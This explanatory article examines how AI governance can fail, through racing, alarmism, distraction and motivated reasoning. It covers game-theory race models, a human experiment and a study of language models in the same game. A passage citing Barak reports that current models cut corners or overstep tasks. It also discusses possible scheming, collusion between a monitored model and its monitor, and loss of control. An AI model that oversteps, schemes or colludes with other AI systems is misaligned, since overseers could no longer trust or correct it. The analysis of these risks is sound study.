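# How efforts to govern advanced AI can go wrong through racing, alarmism, distraction and motivated reasoning

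## What does governing advanced AI involve, and what counts as going wrong?

AI governance is the laws, company rules, standards, agreements and institutions that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the current debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and two kinds of damage. Present harms are the damage AI already causes, such as fraud, discrimination, deepfakes and harm to children. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or comparable damage. Some failures to deal with these dangers come from ignorance, but people sometimes know about a danger, have a remedy and still don't use it.

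### Four layers of rules

The rules that apply most directly to advanced AI are those that companies set for themselves. A safety framework is a company's published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. One capability that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has specified is speeding up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time its AI can do this, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) Anthropic itself judges whether it has reached that point. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the nonprofit METR, who thinks it already has.

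METR is an outside evaluator, an independent organization that tests AI developers' models or inspects their safety work. For now, the developers decide how much METR gets to see, as Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

Law can remove some of that discretion. New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for AI developers, takes effect in January 2027, and the state's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce it, according to FORSMILE's Japanese newsletter *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026). Congress is still arguing over national requirements. Government testing institutes, the third layer, give officials their own technical staff and tools. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, built Inspect, an open-source testing framework that METR (2026) uses for its measurements.

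International agreements are the least developed part of AI governance. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2026) cites a joint roadmap from the US–EU Trade and Technology Council, in which the two sides called shared terminology essential to managing AI risk. Shared terminology falls far short of agreed limits on AI, and the stronger versions are still proposals. One is the "Off Switch" described in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), which is the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier development worldwide on demand.

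### What the rules have to keep up with

Frontier systems in late 2026 are very strong at work that a computer can check and much weaker at work that requires judgement. New models also come out often. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 12 major proprietary models released by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, bringing their total for the year to 44.

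A common measure of AI capability is the length of task a model can finish, counted in the time a human would need. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) traces METR's estimates for programming tasks from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The error bars on the second estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that measurement has not become easier since.

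AI now does a fair amount of the AI research inside the companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone in October, up from 23% in March. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that its models' benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

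Models also have weak spots. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show far less ability than the benchmark trends imply. But PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that a specialised OpenAI model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and that the company limited the model to approved security customers.

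### Five ways to fail

One can sort the ways of mishandling a known danger by what breaks.

- Competitive racing is a failure of incentives. Racing means developing as fast as possible because rivals might get there first, at some cost in safety. Everyone involved may prefer caution and still decide that they can't afford it alone. The alternative is pacing: holding capability growth to a speed that safety work can match.
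- Deliberate acceleration is a failure of values or strategy, if it is a failure at all. People accept that the risk is real and choose speed anyway. Accelerationism is the principled version, the view that people should develop AI faster as a matter of principle.
- Alarmism is a failure of communication: warning more strongly than the evidence available at the time supports. A false alarm is something else, a warning not followed by the event, whether or not it was reasonable when someone gave it.
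- Distraction is a failure of attention, in which effort goes to the wrong problem. The charge usually assumes crowding out, where a gain in attention or resources for one problem causes a loss for another.
- Motivated reasoning is a failure of belief. It means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome, and either money or ideology can make a conclusion welcome. It can lead to regulatory capture, where rules come to serve the firms they were meant to restrain, though plain lobbying can do that with nobody deceived about anything.

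Racing and deliberate acceleration can look identical from outside, but a racer would be relieved if all the rivals agreed to slow down, while a committed accelerationist would object. People in this debate also accuse each other of "alarmism", "distraction" and "ideology", so these labels are not evidence of a failure until someone checks them against a case.

### One file, five bad decisions

A hypothetical regulator can delay a model's release by eight weeks. She knows that, with its safeguards off, the model succeeded in three of twenty attempts at an outside evaluator's hard cyberattack test. It never succeeded with the safeguards on, but the evaluator then found a way around them in two days. The developer can fix this weakness in eight weeks. The model also writes convincing scam messages in forty languages. The nearest foreign rival is about three months behind. A sensible regulator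 would probably order the delay, since eight weeks is shorter than the developer's lead, and also act on the scams.

Under racing pressure, she agrees with all of that and approves the release anyway. She reasons that if she refuses, the country next door will approve it immediately and get the launch and the jobs. Her counterpart there is reasoning the same way about her country.

An accelerationist in her position would sign even if there were no neighbour. He believes that powerful AI will cure diseases and that people will die if it is delayed, so he accepts the risk of an attack. That trade isn't irrational in itself, but he makes the mistake of not asking how much of the medical benefit would be lost in an eight-week delay.

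Alarmism would lead the regulator to ban the model outright. She would tell the press that it can bring down the power grid, though three successes in twenty attempts on a test come nowhere near showing that. Security firms would lose a tool for finding holes in their own systems, and people may be less likely to believe her when she next has stronger evidence.

If her attention fails, she spends the whole hearing on the scam messages, which are vivid and already have victims, and approves the release with a rule on labelling, while nobody reads the cyber annex. She can also make the opposite mistake, where she fixes the cyber problem, feels that she has dealt with the model, and lets the scam-writing through.

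The motivated reasoner does read the annex. She has promised the public major AI investment, so she notices that twenty runs is a small sample, that the test was artificial, and that real attackers have less patience than evaluators. Each point has some merit, but she would not have raised any of them against a result she liked. A regulator who had spent a career warning about AI might do the same with the safeguarded runs by taking twenty failures as a sign that the model was hiding its ability.

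Four of these routes can lead to the same approval, but the remedy depends on the route. A treaty with the neighbouring country would fix the racing case but would not help where the regulator skipped the annex.

### Bad process, bad outcome

A decision should be judged by what the person knew or could easily have found out, and by whether she weighed it honestly. If the regulator approves the release without opening the file, she is reckless even if nothing bad happens. If she instead orders the delay and the developer closes the hole, she has decided well, even if attackers get in through a different hole that nobody could have found.

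When disasters are rare, outcomes are especially poor evidence of how well decisions were made. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 44 models released in 2026 carried an independent 1% chance of catastrophe. The chance of a year without one would still be about 64%, so a year without a catastrophe would be likely whether the releases were safe or that dangerous. Similarly, if someone correctly warns of a 10% chance of disaster, no disaster will follow nine times out of ten, but that doesn't make the warning alarmist.

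### How large is the risk?

Even perfect knowledge of how someone reached a decision won't settle whether it was a failure. Write *p* for the chance that the release leads to disaster if the hole stays open, *r* for the share of that chance the delay removes, *L* for the damage and *C* for the cost of waiting. The delay is worth it when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose waiting costs $200 million, the disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, and the fix halves the risk. Waiting then breaks even if the chance of disaster is 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. A regulator who puts the chance at 1% expects the delay to save $5 billion. A colleague who puts it at 1 in 100,000 expects it to save $5 million and sees the other $195 million as waste. Both may have read the file carefully, but the regulator will think the colleague has given in to industry pressure, and the colleague will think the regulator is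 an alarmist.

Informed people do seem to differ by that much. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe that AI development on its default course is highly likely to end in catastrophe, including human extinction. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or the government will be overthrown. Mother Jones, which collected his warning and several others, treats an overthrow that soon as an outlier view even among people who fear AI takeover. Most of them think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away, and many critics reject the premises altogether.

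In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak, who has ties to both Harvard and OpenAI, calls himself an optimist and thinks that things will more likely than not go well. His reason is that today's models, though they cut corners or overstep to finish a job, mostly don't pretend to do one task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If that holds, developers can use one model to monitor another without worrying that the two will collude. Barak grants that such scheming could emerge as models improve. Barnett and Scher are more pessimistic. They argue that researchers have no robust way to steer these systems, so we should expect to lose control by default once AI far surpasses people.

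They also disagree about defence. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity and is less sure about biology, while Barnett and Scher think biological weapons look much easier to build than to defend against. METR's findings at Anthropic and Naam's data on real work support opposite conclusions about the pace of progress. Neither end of the range is neutral, since OpenAI sells frontier models and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute exists to address the dangers of smarter-than-human AI.

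People also disagree about how much harm caution can do. Restricting a dangerous model protects against misuse, but Barak worries that it also leaves the best AI in the hands of a few companies and officials, which he considers another kind of catastrophe. Barnett and Scher partly agree. They rate their preferred global halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but medium-risk for locking in an authoritarian regime. So two people could agree on the chance of a cyberattack and still disagree about whether the regulator should wait.

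### Where the five fit in the AI Risk Repository

The five failures can be compared with the AI Risk Repository, the broadest existing catalogue of AI risks. Slattery and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier classifications and sorted them into 24 subdomains. One subdomain, "competitive dynamics", covers developers or states that rush to build and deploy AI for strategic or economic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Another, "governance failure", covers regulation and oversight that can't keep pace with the technology.

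Racing fits the first category almost exactly. Deliberate acceleration fits only when the aim is to beat a rival. "Governance failure" is a different sort of category because it describes the condition of the rules without specifying the cause, which could be any of the five.

Alarmism, distraction and motivated reasoning have no subdomain of their own. The closest one covers AI-generated misinformation and its effect on what the public believes, rather than people's misjudgments about AI. The gap makes sense because the project set out to list risks from AI, not errors in responding to them. The team also discarded entries that named regulation without explaining how it was a risk.

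The repository also doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is, or how the risks interact, as its creators acknowledge. For these five failures, the interactions may matter most. Barak guesses that if the arrival of human-level AI goes badly, it will be through an accumulation of smaller problems. In his example, an overreaction to one danger starts an arms race. Job losses turn the public against AI, a terrorist attack that falls short of catastrophe makes the US government panic, and officials pull new models from general release. Development continues in secret, for research and national security, and China responds with its own secret effort.

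## Why would developers cut safety when none of them wants a disaster?

Nobody in Barak's scenario sets out to start the arms race. Two game-theory models show how self-interested developers can race into danger even when they are well informed, but the models have opposite implications for whether developers should know how far along their rivals are.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the older model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and picks a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

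A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. At enmity 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at enmity 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the strongest team leads the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the runner-up gets *s*(1 − *e*). So the runner-up stays behind as long as

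*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ,

which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ / *e*. The runner-up will overtake any leader that is safer than this. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice, the leader's safety is therefore

min(1, Δ / *e*).

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. Halving enmity to 0.4 raises safety to 0.5 and lowers the chance of disaster to 50%. At enmity of 0.2 or below, the leader can choose total safety.

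In the first case, if the leader starts at total safety, the runner-up can win with safety just under 0.8. Winning that way is worth almost 0.8 to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth 0.2, so it cuts safety. The leader then cuts its own safety slightly to get back in front, and the runner-up cuts again. The cutting stops when the leader reaches 0.25. At that point the runner-up could overtake only by dropping to 0.05, and a 5% chance of success is worth the same to it as letting the leader win (0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05).

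The stronger team comes first whether or not the teams cut safety. If both had kept to total safety, their payoffs would have been four times higher, at 1 instead of 0.25 for the leader and 0.2 instead of 0.05 for the runner-up. But total safety doesn't last without enforcement, because the runner-up gains by cutting safety first.

Armstrong and his co-authors see a few ways to reduce the pressure to cut safety. Enmity falls when teams trust each other, share discoveries or merge into joint projects, and mergers also leave fewer competitors. Funders can favour technical approaches in which skipping precautions saves little time, because when winning depends far more on skipping precautions than on skill, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

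### When knowledge makes the race worse

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised by their result about information. They assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*, so skill matters more than corner-cutting when *µ* is high. They compared teams that know everything with teams that know nothing, not even their own capability.

A team that knows nothing has a 1/*n* chance of winning against *n* − 1 equally ignorant rivals. If it cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it does win, an expected cost of ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at *s* = *µ* / (*en*), or at total safety if that comes to more than 1. Putting some values into the formulas for each case gives these chances of disaster:

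| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, teams are safest when they don't know anyone's position, including their own. A runner-up that knows it trails by 0.05 knows exactly how much safety to give up to win. If it doesn't know where it stands, the same cut improves its odds only a little. Each extra piece of information makes teams less safe, except in the last row, where enmity is low and skill matters little. There, teams are safer knowing every team's position than knowing only their own.

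More teams usually raise the risk too, as the second row shows. But they can lower it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues thought the assumption that a team doesn't know its own capability described AI research in 2013 fairly well, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. It describes 2026 less well, because companies now test their models constantly and publish many of the scores. The right-hand column is therefore closer to the present race.

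### A race that can slow down

The teams in that model choose only once, whereas real developers choose again every few months and can see some of what their rivals did last time. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for companies to pace the frontier. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) then asked when profit-seeking firms would do so without a government forcing them.

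Their model has two firms, each choosing a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) at every moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and institutional preparation, rises at a fixed speed *g*, slower than racing. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face the same hazard, a chance of disaster per unit of time that may grow with the distance from the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β.

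Start with both firms level with each other and with the threshold. If both race, each firm's profit grows at α − β. If both pace at speed *g*, profit grows at only *g*(α − β), but the hazard never appears. A profit stream that grows at rate *q* is worth 1 / (*r* − *q*) times its starting level, where *r* is the rate at which the firm discounts future money. A constant hazard λ acts like extra discounting, because the firm might not be around to collect. So the two plans are worth

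joint pacing: 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

joint racing: 1 / (*r* + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth more when its denominator is smaller. The discount rate cancels, which leaves

λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β).

With *g* = 0.5, α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.10, or 10% a year. Profits grow by 20% a year under racing and 10% under pacing, so a 10% yearly hazard of losing everything cancels out the extra growth from racing. If the hazard rises as the firms move further from the threshold, one can use the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.

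Below that 10% cutoff, firms won't pace forever. Whatever its rival does, a firm can race and get at least as much as it would if both raced, so a promise to pace won't last. At a constant hazard of 9% a year, racing would still be the profitable choice, though the chance of a disaster within ten years would be about 59%. The firms accept that risk because the only loss they count is their own future profit. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier if the firms felt any of the harm to everyone else.

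The second cutoff is (1 − *g*)α, which is 25% a year here. Between 10% and 25%, racing and pacing are both equilibria. With a hazard of 15% and a discount rate of 30%, pacing is worth five years of current profit and racing is worth four, so both firms would rather pace, but both race if each expects the other to. The hazard depends on whichever firm is ahead, so a firm that is level with a racing rival can't reduce the danger by slowing down. A firm with a lead can, but only until the rival catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. The leader therefore races, even though it gains only about 1.5% by doing so.

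Above 25%, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never slows, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium. The cutoff contains α instead of α − β because a firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth while its rival keeps progressing.

A more dangerous technology is therefore easier to pace, at least among firms that see the danger. Faster safety progress also helps. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs for a constant hazard fall to 4% and 10%, so racing is no longer an equilibrium at our 15% hazard. In this model, safety research is valuable partly because it reduces what firms give up by holding back. But when the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

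Cooperation between firms isn't always safe, either. When profits grow fast enough compared with the hazard and the discount rate, as they do in our 15% example, both firms can earn more by agreeing to take turns pushing ahead into the danger zone than by pacing. A regulator who saw two rivals coordinating their development schedules would need to check whether they had agreed to pace themselves or to take turns pushing ahead.

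### Starting late and hiding progress

The analysis so far assumes that the firms start at the safety threshold. If they start above it, they have to pause while safety catches up. During the pause they give up growth but still face the hazard, because the systems they have already built remain dangerous. With a hazard of 15% and a discount rate of 30%, two tied firms in the model would pause for up to about a year and then pace. If safety needed longer than that to catch up, they would race on. So the same two firms could keep to a limit agreed today but reject an identical one a few years later, if safety had fallen too far behind by then.

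Secrecy adds another problem because companies use new models internally before releasing them, so rivals see progress late. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. In the middle region, both firms keep pacing because if either races, the other will too. But with a lag of *L* years, a firm that cheats can run at full speed for *L* years before its rival notices, which gives it a lasting lead of *L*(1 − *g*).

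Their formula for the longest tolerable lag gives about 22 months when the constant hazard is 15% and about four months when it is 11%, with the other numbers as before. These figures aren't forecasts, since α and β are invented for the example, but they show how quickly the amount of secrecy that pacing can tolerate shrinks as the case for pacing gets weaker. Pacing fails below the lower cutoff even with complete openness, and it holds above the upper cutoff however long the lag is.

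Information about rivals increases the danger in one model and reduces it in the other because developers can do different things with it. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, a team learns how strong its rivals are and then chooses once, with no chance to respond to their choices, so it can use the information only to decide how much safety to drop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can use information to detect cheating and retaliate, and the prospect of being caught deters them from cheating. Armstrong and colleagues noticed part of this, warning in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that agreements need.

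"Transparency" therefore covers two policies that could have opposite effects. Telling everyone who is ahead could intensify the race if there is no agreement in place. Confirming that each company is keeping to an agreed pace makes the agreement easier to maintain. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator embedded in the companies, such as METR, could provide this confirmation by tracking progress on unreleased models.

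Their model probably fits the present situation better, because companies release models several times a year and can respond to each other. The older model would apply again if a company believed that one breakthrough, such as an AI that rapidly improves itself, would give it a lead that rivals could never close. A rival's threat to race later would then do little to deter the company, because it would expect to have already won.

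### People in a laboratory race

Both models assume that developers calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behaved in an experimental race. They recruited 471 participants online, 340 of whom finished, and their main regressions cover 338 people in 172 pairs.

Each participant ran a company and competed against one other company. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in that round, whatever the rival chose. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

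The price of Unsafe came at the end. A winner faced a risk of a setback that wiped out all its points from the race, and the risk grew with the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe. For a company that chose Unsafe every time, the risk reached a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers faced no setback. The paper's payoff formulas give these average earnings, in points, for players who never change their approach:

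| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Unsafe against a Safe rival | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe against an Unsafe rival | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and neither held. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time at 90% risk and 55.8% at 60%. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles before the race, to predict their choices, but it did not.

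The payoffs in the table may explain the first failure. At both risk levels, Safe is the better reply to a rival who always plays Safe, and Unsafe is the better reply to a rival who always plays Unsafe, though at 90% the margin is only 6.8 points to 5.4. The middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model has the same structure, with each firm doing whatever it expects the other to do. Raising the risk from 60% to 90% makes an unsafe race much worse for the players but gives neither a reason to stop unilaterally. This is an after-the-fact interpretation that the experiment was not designed to test.

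The researchers added the 10% group later, after the first results surprised them. Those participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time, more often than any other group, and each difference was statistically significant. But they took part in different months, and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The effect of the risk level is no longer significant once the regressions control for nationality, age, sex and risk appetite.

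The opponent's last move did predict people's choices. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a participant would do the same were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the specification, with *p*-values of 0.002 or lower. This is the study's most robust finding, but it was not a registered prediction, and it narrowly misses the usual significance threshold (*p* = 0.057) in the type of regression the researchers had registered. They also caution that it is an association, since each move depends on the whole history of the race and the effect of the last round can't be isolated. Even the fullest model explains little of the variation in people's choices.

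The effect in the paper's title is much weaker. Falling behind predicts Unsafe play in one of the two full specifications (*p* = 0.048) but not in the other (*p* = 0.113), and in the simpler specifications the estimate has the opposite sign. Even in the favourable specification, the estimate applies to rounds after both players had chosen Safe. For a participant who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. The analysis was also exploratory, a search for patterns after the researchers' predictions had failed. People who fall behind may well take more risks, but this experiment only weakly supports this.

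### Strategies that copy each other

To explain the copying, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model, the latest in a series of such race models by Han and various collaborators. Simulated players adopt strategies that earn more than their own and occasionally switch at random, and the researchers track which strategies spread. The model doesn't assume that anyone calculates an equilibrium. Han's earlier models mostly left out players who respond to their rival, but this one includes always Safe, always Unsafe, and two strategies that copy the rival's previous move, one starting Safe and the other starting Unsafe.

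When players imitate success reliably, the strategy of always playing Unsafe dominates at 10% risk, the copier that opens with Unsafe dominates at 60%, and the copier that opens with Safe dominates at 90%. Always playing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of these levels, because a rival can choose Unsafe once, play Safe from then on and win every race by half a step with hardly any risk. Rivals can take advantage of a firm that is safe unconditionally, which is also why Fudenberg and Koh's pacing firms need a threat.

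The model describes people less well. When imitation is reliable, it predicts Unsafe play 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three risk levels, but participants played Unsafe between 56% and 64% of the time at all three. The model matches them reasonably well when imitation is very weak and random switching is common. Much of the simulated behaviour is then random, so the match is little evidence that people use these four strategies.

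At 90% risk, the cautious copier in the model does well against an Unsafe rival partly because it stays half a step behind, loses the race and never faces the setback. This is an odd feature of the experiment, because coming second would not protect anyone in a race towards a catastrophe.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same game with language models as players, on a team that included both researchers from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to that average, at 54%. OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano was lowest at 17%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%, while three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

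Some of the models played more rigidly than the averages suggest. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in essentially every low-risk decision and almost never at high risk. A player facing its own copy should do this, because mutual Unsafe play has the higher payoff at 10% risk and mutual Safe play has the higher payoff at 90%. When the researchers grouped the races by their sequence of moves, human players appeared in all eleven groups, while all of Claude Opus 5's races fell into two.

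These rates depend too much on the prompt to be treated as the models' attitudes to safety. Adding one sentence that described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks could shift the Unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points between the most cautious and most risk-tolerant versions. It is also unclear how well the seven models in the main comparison understood the game, because the researchers tested this only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Qwen recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

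Pham's team also tried races with three, four and five players, which bears on Armstrong's claim that more teams mean more danger. GPT-5-nano's Unsafe rate was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players. But this is weak evidence for or against the claim, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt, and each combination of model, risk level and number of players had only ten races.

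Position in these larger races had no consistent effect either. With no personality in the prompt, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). When the prompt made it a risk-loving executive, it chose Unsafe more often when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal is a selection effect, because a player that often chooses Unsafe moves faster and is therefore more likely to be in the lead. The same problem makes it hard to tell from the human data whether falling behind causes people to take risks.

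### What the models leave out

The largest gap in the experiments is that they didn't include a shared disaster. A setback cost one player a few pounds and left the rival untouched, whereas both theories centre on one developer's risk falling on everyone. Participants also couldn't talk to each other or make an agreement, and there was no regulator. The results are decent evidence that risk-taking spreads from one competitor to another, but they don't show whether executives would behave the same way with a shared catastrophe at stake.

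Both theories assume that safety only slows a developer down. But a real company can lose customers over an unsafe product or win them with a reliable one, and either would weaken the incentive to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms also can't influence the safety threshold, which rises at the same speed whatever they do. In practice, companies do much of the safety research, often on their newest models. A slowdown might free staff to raise the threshold faster, or it might deprive researchers of the systems they need to study. The model leaves out both effects, though they matter for how much a slowdown achieves.

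Two firms can also keep to a shared pace more easily than many firms can. A third developer that joined late could disrupt a pace that the first two were happy to keep, and if it were in another country, a domestic regulator might have no authority over it. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might extend to competition between the United States and China, but their model is of companies that maximise profit, and governments also want other things.

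Both models leave out disagreement about the danger, which is probably their most important omission. In the models, everyone knows the odds of disaster, but informed people in the real debate give estimates that differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose one firm believes racing carries a 15% yearly hazard and its rival believes it carries 1%. With the numbers used above, the rival values racing at about nine years of current profit and pacing at five, so it races. The worried firm can't lower the hazard by slowing down while its rival races, so it races too, even though it believes the race has a 78% chance of ending in disaster within ten years.

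## Have AI companies gone ahead against their own safety judgement?

It is easy to model a company that races despite believing that racing is dangerous, but harder to find a documented example. A real case has to meet three conditions. The company must have stated a safety judgement, either in its published rules or through someone entitled to speak for it. It must have acted against that judgement while still holding it. And competition must have been the reason, so that the company would have waited if it had had no rivals.

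These conditions rule out some things that people treat as proof. If outsiders think a release is reckless but the company sincerely thought it was safe, the company may have judged badly, but it didn't go against its own judgement. A company that changed its mind because of new evidence didn't go against its judgement either. Every frontier developer always has rivals, so the presence of a rival can't explain why a company did one thing rather than another.

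### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical capability creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would be sufficient.

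The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements in any area where another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

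One reasonable argument for the clause is that a safeguard achieves less when an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. But "meaningfully" can be read loosely. Suppose a careless rival's model carries a 2% chance of disaster and OpenAI's well-guarded model adds 0.1 percentage points. If OpenAI loosened its safeguards and added 0.5 points instead, the total would rise from 2.1% to 2.5%, which a company in a hurry could call a small change. If five companies reasoned this way, the total would rise from 2.5% to 4.5%. OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the rival keeps standards from falling indefinitely, but how far any company with such a clause can loosen its safeguards still depends on the most careless developer.

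The clause shows that OpenAI planned for competition to affect its safety requirements, but not that it has ever lowered them for this reason. It would have to announce such a change. In November 2026, the company described the safeguards on its newest flagship model as its strongest yet.

It is less clear whether the clause will last. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company was rewriting the framework because its Astra model had come close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include new rules for model behaviour but no new Preparedness Framework, so the clause may still be in force.

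People also disagree about who applies the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Formally, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. If leadership rejected a recommendation to wait and cited a competitor's launch, that would meet all three conditions.

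### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's case is stronger evidence for the charge, because the company gave competition as its reason. In its original 2023 safety framework, it promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up (quoted in PC Gamer). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the promise as covering both development and deployment.

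Version 3.0 of the framework, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

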